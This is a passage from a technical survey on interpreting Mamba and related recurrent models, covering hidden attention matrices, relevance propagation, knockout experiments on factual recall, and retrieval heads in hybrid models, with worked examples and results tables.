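The last row contains a negative number and sums to 0.9, which is impossible for softmax weights because they are positive and sum to 1. Hidden attention entries are signed multipliers with no fixed total, so the layer can also set every entry in a row close to zero. It then has no excess weight to put on an attention sink.

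Tokens still affect one another's entries through the decays, so a single token can shrink the entries for all earlier tokens at once. For example, if the decay at token 3 were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the last row would be (0.18, −0.4, 2).

The small state also limits how later positions can weight earlier tokens. Rows 2 and 3 weight the first two tokens in the same proportion, 0.9 to −2, because by then the layer has merged them into one number, 0.7, which no later readout can separate. A larger state lets these proportions vary more, but a softmax head keeps every earlier key and value, so its proportions can change at each position.

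A transformer calculates a score for every pair of tokens, and attention knockout sets some of these scores to minus infinity. Mamba's recurrence only updates the state and reads it out, so it has no such scores to change.

Mamba also has far more matrices than a transformer. A transformer layer has one per head, while a Mamba layer has one for each of the $N$ numbers in each channel's state. Ali and colleagues compared a small Mamba vision model with 384 channels to a similar transformer with three heads, and estimated that a Mamba layer typically has about $100N$ times as many matrices. They add up the $N$ matrices within each channel to get $\tilde\alpha$, then average over channels to get one heatmap per layer.

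This average can hide activity, because an entry of 2 in one channel and −2 in another average to zero even though both channels may move information from that token. For their plots of single matrices, Ali and colleagues took absolute values and rescaled them to a common range. The plots therefore don't show signs or original sizes, and some columns with little activity look bright. They look much like plots of transformer attention, with links between distant tokens appearing mainly in deeper layers.

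### Mamba-2 as masked linear attention

For Mamba-2, the resemblance to attention is an exact equivalence. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, designed this version with a single decay $a_t$ for the whole state, a number that depends on the input and, as *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) notes, lies between 0 and 1. A single number can move out of the matrix product, which leaves

$$\tilde\alpha_{ij} = \big(a_i a_{i-1} \cdots a_{j+1}\big)\,\big(C_i \cdot B_j\big).$$

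The second factor is the dot product of a query, $C_i$, and a key, $B_j$. The input $x_j$ acts as the value. The first factor depends only on the decays between the two positions. In the example, the query–key products in the last row are (2, −4, 2) and the decay factors are (0.45, 0.5, 1). Multiplying them entry by entry gives (0.9, −2, 2) again.

*Transformers to SSMs* (2024) describes the decay factors as a learned causal mask. An ordinary causal mask contains only zeros and ones, while this one fades with distance. If every decay factor is 1, the layer becomes plain linear attention, which is attention without the softmax. *Visual Mamba* (2024) notes that the equivalence holds in both directions, so the recurrence and the masked matrix are two ways to compute the same outputs.

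According to *When control meets large language models* (2026), Mamba-2's training algorithm divides the hidden attention matrix into blocks on and off the diagonal. It therefore computes token-to-token entries explicitly within short stretches of text and uses the state to connect the stretches. The original Mamba doesn't reduce to one mask and one set of query–key products, because each number in its state fades at a different rate.

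### Adding the gate and the convolution

The recurrence is only one part of a Mamba block. Before it, a short convolution mixes each position with the few positions before it, and an activation function called SiLU rescales the result. Afterwards, a gate multiplies the output at each position. Zimerman, Ali and Wolf (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, included these parts in a larger matrix:

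$$y = H x, \qquad H = G\,\tilde\alpha\,S\,M .$$

Here $M$ is the convolution written as a matrix. $S$ is a diagonal matrix of the activation's scale factors, and $G$ is a diagonal matrix of the gate's values. Mamba-2 also normalizes the gated output, which adds another diagonal matrix at the front. Zimerman and colleagues derived similar matrices for two other recurrent designs, Griffin and RWKV.

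The convolution can change a heatmap substantially. If it gives each position half of its own input and half of the previous one, and we ignore the activation, the last row of the example changes from (0.9, −2, 2) to (−0.55, 0, 1). Token 1's entry changes sign, and token 2's becomes zero because its contributions through positions 2 and 3 cancel. A gate of 0.1 at position 3 would then shrink the row to (−0.055, 0, 0.1).

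Both rows are correct. The first applies to the inputs after the convolution, when the vector at token 2 already contains part of token 1. The second applies to the inputs before the convolution. A heatmap of either matrix would have the same words along its axes.

### What the equation guarantees

For a given text, the hidden attention matrix reproduces the recurrence's output exactly and is not an estimate fitted after training. If an entry is zero, the corresponding input token adds nothing directly to the corresponding output in that channel.

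The guarantee holds only for the text that produced the matrix. In the example, with inputs of 3, 1 and 2, the matrix suggests that replacing token 2's input with zero would raise the output from 4.7 to 6.7. But a different token would also have its own decay. If its input is zero and its decay is 0.2 instead of 0.9, less of token 1 survives, and the output falls to 0.2 × 3 + 2 × 2 = 4.6 instead of rising to 6.7.

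The rates play the same role as the QK circuit in an attention head. A matrix with fixed entries shows how much of each input the layer passed on, but not how each token influenced those amounts. Ali and colleagues proved that earlier state-space models such as S4 have the same matrices for every input, so a heatmap of one would contain no information about the text.

The activation function, SiLU, causes a similar difficulty. If the convolution adds a contribution $a$ from one token to a contribution $b$ from another, SiLU turns the sum into $(a+b)\,\sigma(a+b)$. Zimerman and colleagues in effect credit the first token with $a\,\sigma(a+b)$. The two tokens' shares add up to the right total, but the first token's share depends on the second token.

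In *LaTIM*, Pitorro and Treviso (2025) instead applied SiLU to each token's part separately. This keeps the tokens apart, but the parts no longer add up exactly, and the average error grew from 0.21 in the first third of a 48-layer Mamba-2 model to 0.57 in the last third. When they trained the model further without the activation, the error fell to zero. This model scored 83.3 on COMET for translation quality, compared with 83.6 for a model trained further with the activation. An exact split between tokens may therefore reduce translation quality only slightly, although the simplified model's decays, inputs and readouts still vary with the text.

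### Tests on images

Ali and colleagues tested their matrices on image classifiers, which treat patches of an image as tokens. They compared a small Vision Mamba model with a vision transformer of similar size. In the perturbation test, they blacked out 10% to 90% of the pixels and averaged the classifier's accuracy. If a heatmap is right, accuracy should fall quickly when the most relevant pixels are blacked out first and slowly when the least relevant are.

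A second test measured how well the heatmap overlapped the object's true outline. Zimerman and colleagues later ran both tests with their larger matrix. The table gives all scores in percent. "Raw" heatmaps average the matrices over layers, rollout multiplies the matrices across layers, and attribution also uses gradients for the predicted class.

| Heatmap | Matrix | Accuracy, most relevant removed first (lower is better) | Accuracy, least relevant removed first (higher is better) | Overlap with object (higher is better) |
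|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Ali and colleagues | 17.3 | 34.0 | 45.1 |
| Raw | Zimerman and colleagues | 13.3 | 47.7 | 47.3 |
| Raw | Transformer attention | 20.7 | 40.8 | 36.9 |
| Rollout | Ali and colleagues | 18.8 | 41.9 | 51.5 |
| Rollout | Zimerman and colleagues | 12.8 | 50.0 | 58.5 |
| Rollout | Transformer attention | 20.6 | 43.5 | 47.9 |
| Attribution | Ali and colleagues | 16.6 | 39.6 | 54.2 |
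| Attribution | Zimerman and colleagues | 11.4 | 51.3 | 62.5 |
| Attribution | Transformer attention | 15.4 | 48.1 | 60.6 |

The comparison between Mamba and the transformer is less reliable. With the first matrix, Mamba's raw attention and rollout gave lower accuracy than the transformer's in both removal orders, but lower accuracy is better in only one of those orders. Ali and colleagues suggest that Mamba may be more sensitive to blacked-out patches, and they warn against using these scores to decide which model is more explainable.

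The comparison between the two Mamba matrices avoids this problem, and the larger matrix did better on every measure. This is good evidence that the recurrence alone leaves out a substantial part of how the block mixes tokens.

Zimerman and colleagues also removed one part of their matrix at a time. Removing the activation barely changed the attribution method's overlap score, from 62.5 to 62.4. Removing the gate lowered it to 55.8, and removing the convolution lowered it to 50.6. The recurrence alone scored 53.2, higher than the version missing only the convolution, so a more complete description of the block does not always produce a better heatmap.

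The overlap test also doesn't measure faithfulness, because a classifier may use pixels outside the object. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) describes an image for which a Vision Mamba model's prediction depended partly on a watermark in Chinese. A faithful heatmap must highlight the watermark, which would lower its score on the overlap test.

### Tests with known answers

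Copying is a better test of whether a heatmap shows the right route, because the correct source of each token is known. Pitorro and Treviso trained small Mamba models to repeat a string of 50 tokens. In the layer that copies, the heatmap should show a diagonal line of cells, each linking a copied token to its source. They scored the heatmaps by average precision, which is 1 if all these cells rank above the rest.

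The matrices from Ali and colleagues scored 0.36 for Mamba and 0.49 for Mamba-2. The method from Pitorro and Treviso scored 0.41 and 0.86. It calculates the full vector that each token contributes, across all channels and after the gate, and measures its length, so opposite signs in different channels can't cancel as they do in an average. Kobayashi and colleagues made a similar correction for transformers.

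The difference was also large in German-to-English translation. Across four models, the alignment error rate against human-made alignments at each method's best layer was 0.84 to 0.85 for the hidden attention matrices and 0.44 to 0.52 for the vector lengths. Averaged hidden attention therefore recovered very little of the word alignment, even though the vectors in the same layers contained much more of it. Pitorro and Treviso did not test the larger matrix from Zimerman and colleagues, which might have narrowed the gap.

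### Relevance propagation instead of attention

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues argue that attention-based explanations of Mamba inherit the weaknesses that Jain and Wallace found in attention, including a possible mismatch between the weights and the input features that matter. Their alternative, MambaLRP, is a form of layer-wise relevance propagation. It passes the model's score for a class backwards through the network, dividing it among the inputs at each step. The total should stay the same from layer to layer, a requirement they call conservation.

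The simplest version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) multiplies each input by its gradient, but in Mamba this breaks conservation in three places. One is the gate. If the recurrence outputs 2 and the gate is 3, their product is 6. Multiplying each factor by its gradient gives 2 × 3 = 6 for the recurrence and 3 × 2 = 6 for the gate, a total of 12 instead of 6. MambaLRP halves both contributions to restore the total to 6. The other two places are SiLU, where it treats the sigmoid factor as a constant, and the recurrence, where it treats $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ as constants.

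The MambaLRP paper tested explanations by removing inputs, either most relevant first or least relevant first, and measuring the area between the two resulting curves of the class score. For Vision Mamba on ImageNet, MambaLRP scored 4.72, compared with 2.68 for Ali and colleagues' attribution method and 2.43 for their version of rollout. For a Mamba language model with 2.8 billion parameters that classified film reviews, the scores were 1.16, 0.34 and 0.45, respectively.

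Most of the improvement depends on the rule for the recurrence. Removing it lowered MambaLRP's score on ImageNet from 4.72 to 0.14, while removing the rule for the gate or for SiLU left the score above 4.0. Holding the rates constant is equivalent to holding the hidden attention matrix constant, so within the recurrence MambaLRP uses the same decomposition as the method its paper criticizes. It does better because it also accounts for the actual inputs, their signs and the later layers. Like the attribution graphs with frozen attention patterns, it leaves out how a token influenced the rates.

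The ranking of methods also depends on the test. On the copying task, MambaLRP had an average precision of 0.22, compared with 0.36 for the hidden attention matrices. This may be partly because MambaLRP combines all layers into one heatmap, while the hidden attention score came from the single layer that copies.

### Comparison with human gaze

*Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) compared heatmaps from image classifiers with recordings of where people looked. The heatmaps came from MambaLRP for Vision Mamba and from a related method for a vision transformer. The table gives two measures of agreement on test images. Overlap compares the maps as probability distributions and is at most 1. Correlation compares their brightness pixel by pixel.

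| Images | Mamba: overlap | Mamba: correlation | Transformer: overlap | Transformer: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.82 | −0.01 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Faces | 0.36 | −0.11 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

Stefani and colleagues interpret the X-ray result as a heatmap that highlights the right region but with the wrong intensities inside it. The near-zero correlation makes this doubtful. If both maps were bright in the same limited region and dark elsewhere, their correlation would be positive, even if their intensities inside the region differed greatly. High overlap with no correlation is more typical of two maps that spread over most of the image.

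The Mamba classifier was also right on only 64% of the X-rays, compared with 81% for the transformer. All the gaze data for these images came from one radiologist. Even a close match with human gaze would only make a heatmap plausible. Stefani and colleagues agree that resembling human attention does not make a model or a method better.

### Signed attribution for Gated DeltaNet

Newer recurrent layers can correct what they have stored. Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Attention Architectures*, describe one of them, Gated DeltaNet. Its state is a matrix $S_t$ that links keys to values. At each token, the layer fades the old memory, checks what it returns for the current key, and writes a correction:

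$$S_t = a_t S_{t-1} + b_t\,\big(v_t - a_t S_{t-1} k_t\big)\, k_t^{\top}, \qquad y_t = S_t q_t .$$

Here $a_t$ sets how much memory the layer keeps, and $b_t$ sets how strongly it writes. Suppose the memory returns 3 for a key of length 1, the layer keeps all of its memory, and a new token has the same key with a value of 5. With $b_t = 0.5$, the layer adds half the difference between 5 and 3, so the memory now returns 4 for that key.

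Unrolling also works for this layer. The hidden attention entry from position $i$ to position $j$ is

$$b_j\, k_j^{\top} \Big[\prod_{m=j+1}^{i} a_m \big(I - b_m k_m k_m^{\top}\big)\Big]\, q_i .$$

A token between $j$ and $i$ can only shrink all earlier entries together in Mamba-2, but in Gated DeltaNet it can also erase a particular entry. In the example, the earlier value's weight falls from 1 to 0.5, and with $b_t = 1$ it would fall to zero. A third token's key can therefore remove the edge between two tokens, so attribution should account for keys and gates as well as values.

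Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, do this by comparing two complete runs of the model.

1. They run the model on the original prompt and record the log-probability of a fixed response.
2. They replace chosen prompt tokens with an end-of-text marker and record the log-probability of the same response.
3. They work backwards from the difference, dividing it among the inputs of each operation according to how much those inputs changed between the runs.

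The third step differs most clearly from ordinary gradients where the model multiplies two changing quantities. Suppose a gate falls from 2 to 1 and the number it multiplies falls from 3 to 1. Their product falls by 5, from 6 to 1. Gradients from the original run would give an estimated fall of 1 × 3 + 2 × 2 = 7. DeltaTrace instead multiplies each factor's change by the other factor's average across the two runs, which assigns 1 × 2 = 2 to the gate and 2 × 1.5 = 3 to the other number, for the correct total of 5.

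Applying such rules throughout the network gives each token a positive or negative score. Liang and colleagues prove that the scores add up to the measured difference. Unlike MambaLRP, the method doesn't hold the routing constant, so a token's score includes the effect it has by changing a key, a query or a gate.

DeltaTrace was tested on Qwen3.5-9B, a hybrid of attention and Gated DeltaNet layers, with 1,243 examples from 13 tasks. The main test removed the highest-ranked tokens step by step and measured how quickly the response became less likely. DeltaTrace did better than an earlier method, FlashTrace, on nine of the 13 tasks. For questions that required combining several facts, the top-ranked sentences, limited to 30% of the text, included all the supporting facts in 95.8% of cases with DeltaTrace and 58.3% with FlashTrace.

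The removal test uses the same end-of-text marker as the method's own comparison run, which may favour DeltaTrace. The model also has ordinary attention layers, so the results don't show how well the rules for Gated DeltaNet work by themselves.

A token's score also isn't the effect of removing that token alone. In the product example, lowering only the gate from 2 to 1 reduces the result by 3, although the gate's share of the joint change is 2. The proof guarantees the total, but the individual shares depend on the choice to split interactions equally, and a different rule could divide the same total differently.

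## Facts and retrieval in Mamba: testing hidden attention by intervention

A hidden attention matrix shows how much of each earlier token a Mamba layer passes on, but not whether the prediction depends on that token. Researchers have tested this by removing entries from the matrix, much as attention knockout removes edges in a transformer. Fully cutting one token off from another is harder in Mamba, because information can also travel between them outside the recurrence.

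### Blocking a token's influence on all later tokens

Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, studied factual recall in Mamba-2.8b, which has 64 layers. They first tried to remove one token's influence on a later position by calculating what the recurrence had carried between the two and subtracting it from the later position's output. But the model could often still use the token in copying and recall tasks.

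They attributed this to the short convolution before the recurrence. The convolution spans four positions, so the three positions after a token also contain part of that token, and the recurrence carries this part forward too. The activation function after the convolution makes it hard to calculate exactly how much to subtract.

The three-token example from the previous section, with its half-and-half convolution, shows how misleading such a cut can be. Token 1's multiplier of −0.55 at token 3 is the sum of two routes, 0.45 through position 1 and −1 through position 2. Zeroing the entry for position 1 leaves only the −1, which nearly doubles the size of token 1's influence.

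Mamba models appear to rely on the convolution. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small models on lists of keys and values, such as "A 2 C 3 F 9", followed by a key whose value the model had to give. Mamba failed without the convolution or with one that covered only the current token, but learned the task once the convolution also covered the previous token. Interventions inside the layers indicated that the convolution linked keys to values and the recurrence only retrieved them. On a second task, where a key and its value could be further apart, Mamba learned without the convolution by using two layers, much like induction heads in a transformer.

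Sharma and colleagues settled for a coarser method. For 700 facts, they replaced the vector that a token feeds into the convolution with an average over 10,000 tokens of other text, in windows of 10 layers. This blocks the token's influence on every later position.

Blocking non-subject words in early-middle layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 50%. Blocking the subject had a large effect in early layers, where the model has to combine the parts of a name, and again in layers 43 to 48. Sharma and colleagues concluded that these later layers carry information from the subject to later tokens, as attention does in GPT models.

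The method can't show which later position depended on the information, so Sharma and colleagues make no strong claim about the last position. The average vector also produces its own decay, so the replacement changes how much information from earlier tokens remains in the state.

### Setting single entries to zero

Endy and colleagues set the hidden attention entry from a chosen token to the last position to zero, in every channel and in windows of nine layers. This is the same subtraction that Sharma and colleagues tried first, so it also lets information leak through the convolution. A large effect still shows that the direct entries matter, but a small effect is weak evidence that they don't.

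Zeroing a hidden attention entry leaves the others unchanged because the entries have no fixed sum, whereas masking a transformer's attention score before the softmax changes the other weights. In the three-token example without the convolution, zeroing the first entry of the last row reduces the output by 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, from 4.7 to 2.

Blocking a token also leaves its decay in place. If we zero the entry for token 2, that token contributes nothing, but its decay of 0.9 still shrinks what is left of token 1. The closest equivalent in a transformer is setting an attention weight to zero after the softmax.

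Endy and colleagues tested Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and GPT-2 on 672 CounterFact prompts that all their models answered correctly. They also included Falcon-Mamba, a seven-billion-parameter model with the Mamba-1 design. For GPT-2 they used Geva and colleagues' code, which masks before the softmax, so some of the differences between GPT-2 and the Mamba models could come from the intervention.

### What Mamba and GPT-2 have in common

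The table summarizes how blocking each link to the last position changed the probability of the right answer.

| Blocked source | GPT-2 | Mamba-1 and Falcon-Mamba | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Falls in late-intermediate layers | Falls in late-intermediate layers | Falls in late-intermediate layers |
| Relation words | Falls most in the earliest layers | Falls in later layers, then rises sharply | Falls in later layers, then rises sharply |
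| First token | Falls markedly | Little effect | Little effect |
| Last token itself | Little effect | Falls in later layers, then rises to nearly 1 | Little effect |

The result for the subject is the best supported. Endy and colleagues found the effect at roughly 70% of the models' depth, which is within the range of layers 43 to 48 of Mamba-2.8b (67% to 75%). The two interventions have different faults, so their agreement is good evidence that information about the subject moves at this depth. The same pattern appeared in smaller versions of each model and in several Llama 3 and Mistral models.

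Mamba doesn't show the first-token effect, which fits the evidence that it doesn't need attention sinks. Part of the effect in GPT-2 may be an artifact of masking a sink.

The results for the relation words are harder to interpret, because Sharma and colleagues found that these words had their largest effect in early-middle layers of Mamba. The two results are compatible if information about the relation first moves among the relation words and reaches the last position later. Sharma and colleagues' method blocks both movements, while Endy and colleagues' blocks only the second. The convolution may also hide an early effect, because zeroing entries doesn't block it. In "Beats Music is owned by", the words "is owned" are close enough to "by" for the convolution to carry their information there. Endy and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't explain the role of the convolution or the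 gate.

### A cut that raises the right answer to nearly 1

When Endy and colleagues cut the last token's link to itself in the final nine layers of Mamba-1 and Falcon-Mamba, the probability of the right answer rose to nearly 1, whatever it had been before. By cutting the link in fewer layers at a time, they traced the increase in Mamba-1 to the last layer alone. They call the result surprising and do not explain it.

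The cut may have raised the right answer's probability to nearly 1 by making the model more confident in its first choice, rather than by removing a link that suppressed the right answer. The test can't distinguish these explanations because it used only prompts that the model already answered correctly. For example, if the right answer is twice as likely as its nearest rival, multiplying all the logits by 10 makes it about 1,000 times as likely without adding any information about the fact. Repeating the cut on prompts that the model gets wrong would test this explanation. If the wrong answer's probability also rose to nearly 1, that would suggest the cut increases confidence rather than accuracy.

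### Feature knockout

Zeroing an entry in every channel doesn't show which channels carried the information. Endy and colleagues therefore developed feature knockout, which zeroes the entry in only some channels. Their "features" are the channels of the recurrence, not the directions with recognizable meanings that earlier sections called features.

The method sorts channels by how quickly they forget. Each number in a channel's state has a learned base decay $\bar A$ between 0 and 1, and the text determines the step size $\Delta_t$ at each token. Between positions $j$ and $i$, the state shrinks by a factor of

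$$\prod_{t=j+1}^{i} \bar A^{\Delta_t} = \bar A^{\,\sum_{t=j+1}^{i} \Delta_t}.$$

If the step sizes add up to 10, a base decay of 0.99 keeps about 90% of the earlier information, while a base decay of 0.5 keeps about 0.1%. Endy and colleagues call the slowest-decaying third of channels context-dependent and the fastest-decaying third context-independent.

Cutting the link from the subject to the last position in only the slow channels had nearly the same effect as cutting it in all channels. Cutting it in the fast channels had little or no effect. The formula partly predicts this, because a channel that forgets quickly has entries near zero for distant tokens, which leaves little to remove. The more informative result is that the slow channels, one third of the total, account for nearly the whole effect. Slow and fast channels behaved similarly for the relation words, the first token and the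 last token.

### Gather heads and aggregate heads

Recalling a fact draws on knowledge in the model's weights, while retrieval means finding something in the prompt. In transformers, a small share of attention heads, often called retrieval heads, does much of this work. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, found that these heads divide it into two steps, which they illustrate with a multiple-choice question:

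1. A gather head collects each option into one position. At the line break after "B. Access Point", it attends to the tokens of that option and writes a summary of them.
2. An aggregate head in a later layer attends from the end of the prompt to these line breaks, with the most weight on the one that follows the right option.

To find the heads, they removed layers from the end of Llama-3.1-8B and tested what remained on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Accuracy on other knowledge tests declined gradually, but accuracy on MMLU held steady until they removed one particular layer, and then collapsed. They kept the model up to that layer and removed all but the important heads from its last two layers.

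They did the same with two state-space models, treating their hidden attention matrices as heads. Llamba-8B is a Mamba-2 model trained to imitate Llama, and each of its heads is a group of channels. In Falcon-Mamba-7B, each head is a single channel. The table gives accuracy on MMLU, where random guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Gather and aggregate heads kept | Both kinds | No gather heads | No aggregate heads | Neither |
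|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 and 1 | 66.3% | 24.4% | 25.6% | 25.6% |
| Llamba-8B | 1 and 2 | 58.9% | 42.2% | 38.0% | 29.8% |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 4 and 4 | 52.3% | 35.9% | 39.4% | 25.0% |

Removing one head from the pruned Llama reduces its accuracy to chance, but the pruning had already removed heads that might have compensated. The same heads matter less in the full model. Its accuracy at looking up a value in a list of 20 pairs was 85.6% with all heads, 76% without the gather head and 62% without the aggregate head.

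Bick and colleagues also tested whether the attention patterns described the mechanism correctly. They masked each gather head to attend only within an option and each aggregate head to attend only to the ends of options. The masked models, including the two state-space models, did as well on MMLU as the unmasked ones. These parts of the patterns are therefore enough for the task, which is stronger evidence for the mechanism than a plot alone.

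The state-space models carry out both steps less sharply. Their gather heads spill over from one option into the next, and their aggregate heads also attend to tokens near the line breaks. Bick and colleagues attribute this to the fixed-size state, which blurs the boundaries between segments.

Arora and colleagues, in contrast, found that Mamba usually retrieves a value within one layer. Bick and colleagues attribute the difference to that study's very small models and artificial tasks. The two accounts also overlap, since Arora and colleagues found an association step followed by a retrieval step within that layer.

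### Removing retrieval heads from complete models

Bick and colleagues next ranked the heads of complete models by how much removing each one reduced performance on the lookup task, then removed the top 20 together. LAMBADA tests how well a model predicts the last word of a passage.

| Model | MMLU | Knowledge tests | LAMBADA perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, transformer | 68.1% → 38.1% | 68.5% → 64.8% | 3.4 → 6.8 |
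| Llamba-8B, state-space | 60.7% → 59.0% | 69.1% → 68.6% | 4.1 → 7.0 |
| Zamba2-7B, hybrid | 65.1% → 57.3% | 70.6% → 67.5% | 3.1 → 5.2 |

Removing the heads hardly changed Llamba's MMLU score, and Bick and colleagues conclude that the model spreads retrieval over many weaker heads. However, its perplexity on LAMBADA rose by 71%, so the removed heads were not redundant for every task. Ranking heads by removing them one at a time can also miss important heads when others compensate, which would make a model with many overlapping heads look more robust than it is.

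A replacement experiment gives more direct evidence that aggregation is a weak point. Bick and colleagues built a version of Llamba by training each layer separately to imitate the corresponding layer of Llama. It scored 33% on MMLU, while Llama scored 67%. They then replaced one layer at a time with the original Llama layer. Most replacements had little effect or made the model worse, but restoring layer 17 raised the score to 50%. Restoring only the aggregate head from the earlier experiments raised it to 44%, and adding a second head from that layer raised it to 50%.

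### Hybrids that leave retrieval to attention

In models that combine attention with state-space layers, attention seems to perform the aggregation. Bick and colleagues blocked the output of nine attention heads in Zamba2-7B at the last position only. MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while accuracy on knowledge tests stayed at about 70%.

*Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (Michalak and Abreu, 2025) found a similar dependence in two RecurrentGemma models and in Jamba-Mini-1.6. The task was to find one statement hidden in a long, irrelevant text. Every model scored 0% when all attention outputs were removed during generation, even when the prompt repeated the text and the question. In Jamba, keeping only the roughly 15% of heads with the most concentrated attention weights was enough for near-perfect retrieval.

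They also edited the attention weights of the smaller RecurrentGemma directly. While the model generated its answer, they either removed its attention to the hidden statement or gave every token of the statement the same average weight. Accuracy fell from 50.3% to 3.7% in both cases. The model therefore needed the right weights on individual tokens, not just attention to the statement as a whole. When they instead removed attention to everything except the statement, accuracy rose to 85.7%.

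Michalak and Abreu conclude that retrieval in hybrids depends exclusively on attention. Their experiments show that attention is necessary, but the state-space layers could still prepare information that the attention heads need.

If only a few heads need attention, a model can do without most of the other attention heads. Bick, Xing and Gu (2026), in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, built such models in three steps.

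1. They removed each head of a trained transformer in turn and measured the loss of accuracy on the lookup task.
2. They kept the heads whose removal did the most damage and replaced all the others with recurrent heads based on Mamba-2.
3. They trained the resulting hybrid to imitate the original transformer.

The table shows results for Llama-3.2-1B, which has 512 attention heads. SWDE tests whether a model can extract information from web pages. The last column compares the hybrid's average score on five retrieval-heavy tests with the original's.

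| Attention heads kept | Lookup task | SWDE | MMLU | Share of original's retrieval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2% | 27.7% | 39.2% | 49.2% |
| 5 | 90.0% | 66.0% | 40.3% | 88.3% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 71.1% | 42.1% | 95.0% |
| 20 | 99.3% | 72.5% | 43.0% | 95.8% |
| Original transformer | 99.3% | 78.6% | 46.0% | 100% |

Ten heads, or 2% of the total, recover most of the lost ability. The average somewhat overstates the method's success because it includes the lookup task that Bick and colleagues used to choose the heads. Without that task, the share still rises from 66% with no attention heads to 93% with ten. The choice of heads matters more than their number. A hybrid that kept all 64 heads in layers 1 and 13 recovered only 81.0%.

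Keeping these heads also allows a smaller recurrent state. With 20 attention heads, shrinking each recurrent head's state dimension from 64 to 8 lowered the share from 95.8% to 90.0%. Bick and colleagues calculate that a hybrid with ten attention heads and the smaller state needs 11.0 MB of memory for a 4,096-token text, compared with 35.8 MB for a hybrid that keeps a quarter of its attention layers and 134.2 MB for the original transformer. They measured accuracy with the smaller state using 20 heads, so the ten-head version may lose more accuracy.

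The separation between the two kinds of head is incomplete. Bick and colleagues removed heads one at a time from the hybrid with 20 attention heads. Accuracy on the lookup task fell below 70% when they removed any one of 11 attention heads, but also when they removed any one of five recurrent heads, out of 492. Removing one recurrent head in layer 9 lowered accuracy to 1.6%. They tested only models with fewer than three billion parameters, and they note that multi-step retrieval may depend on heads that the lookup task does not identify.
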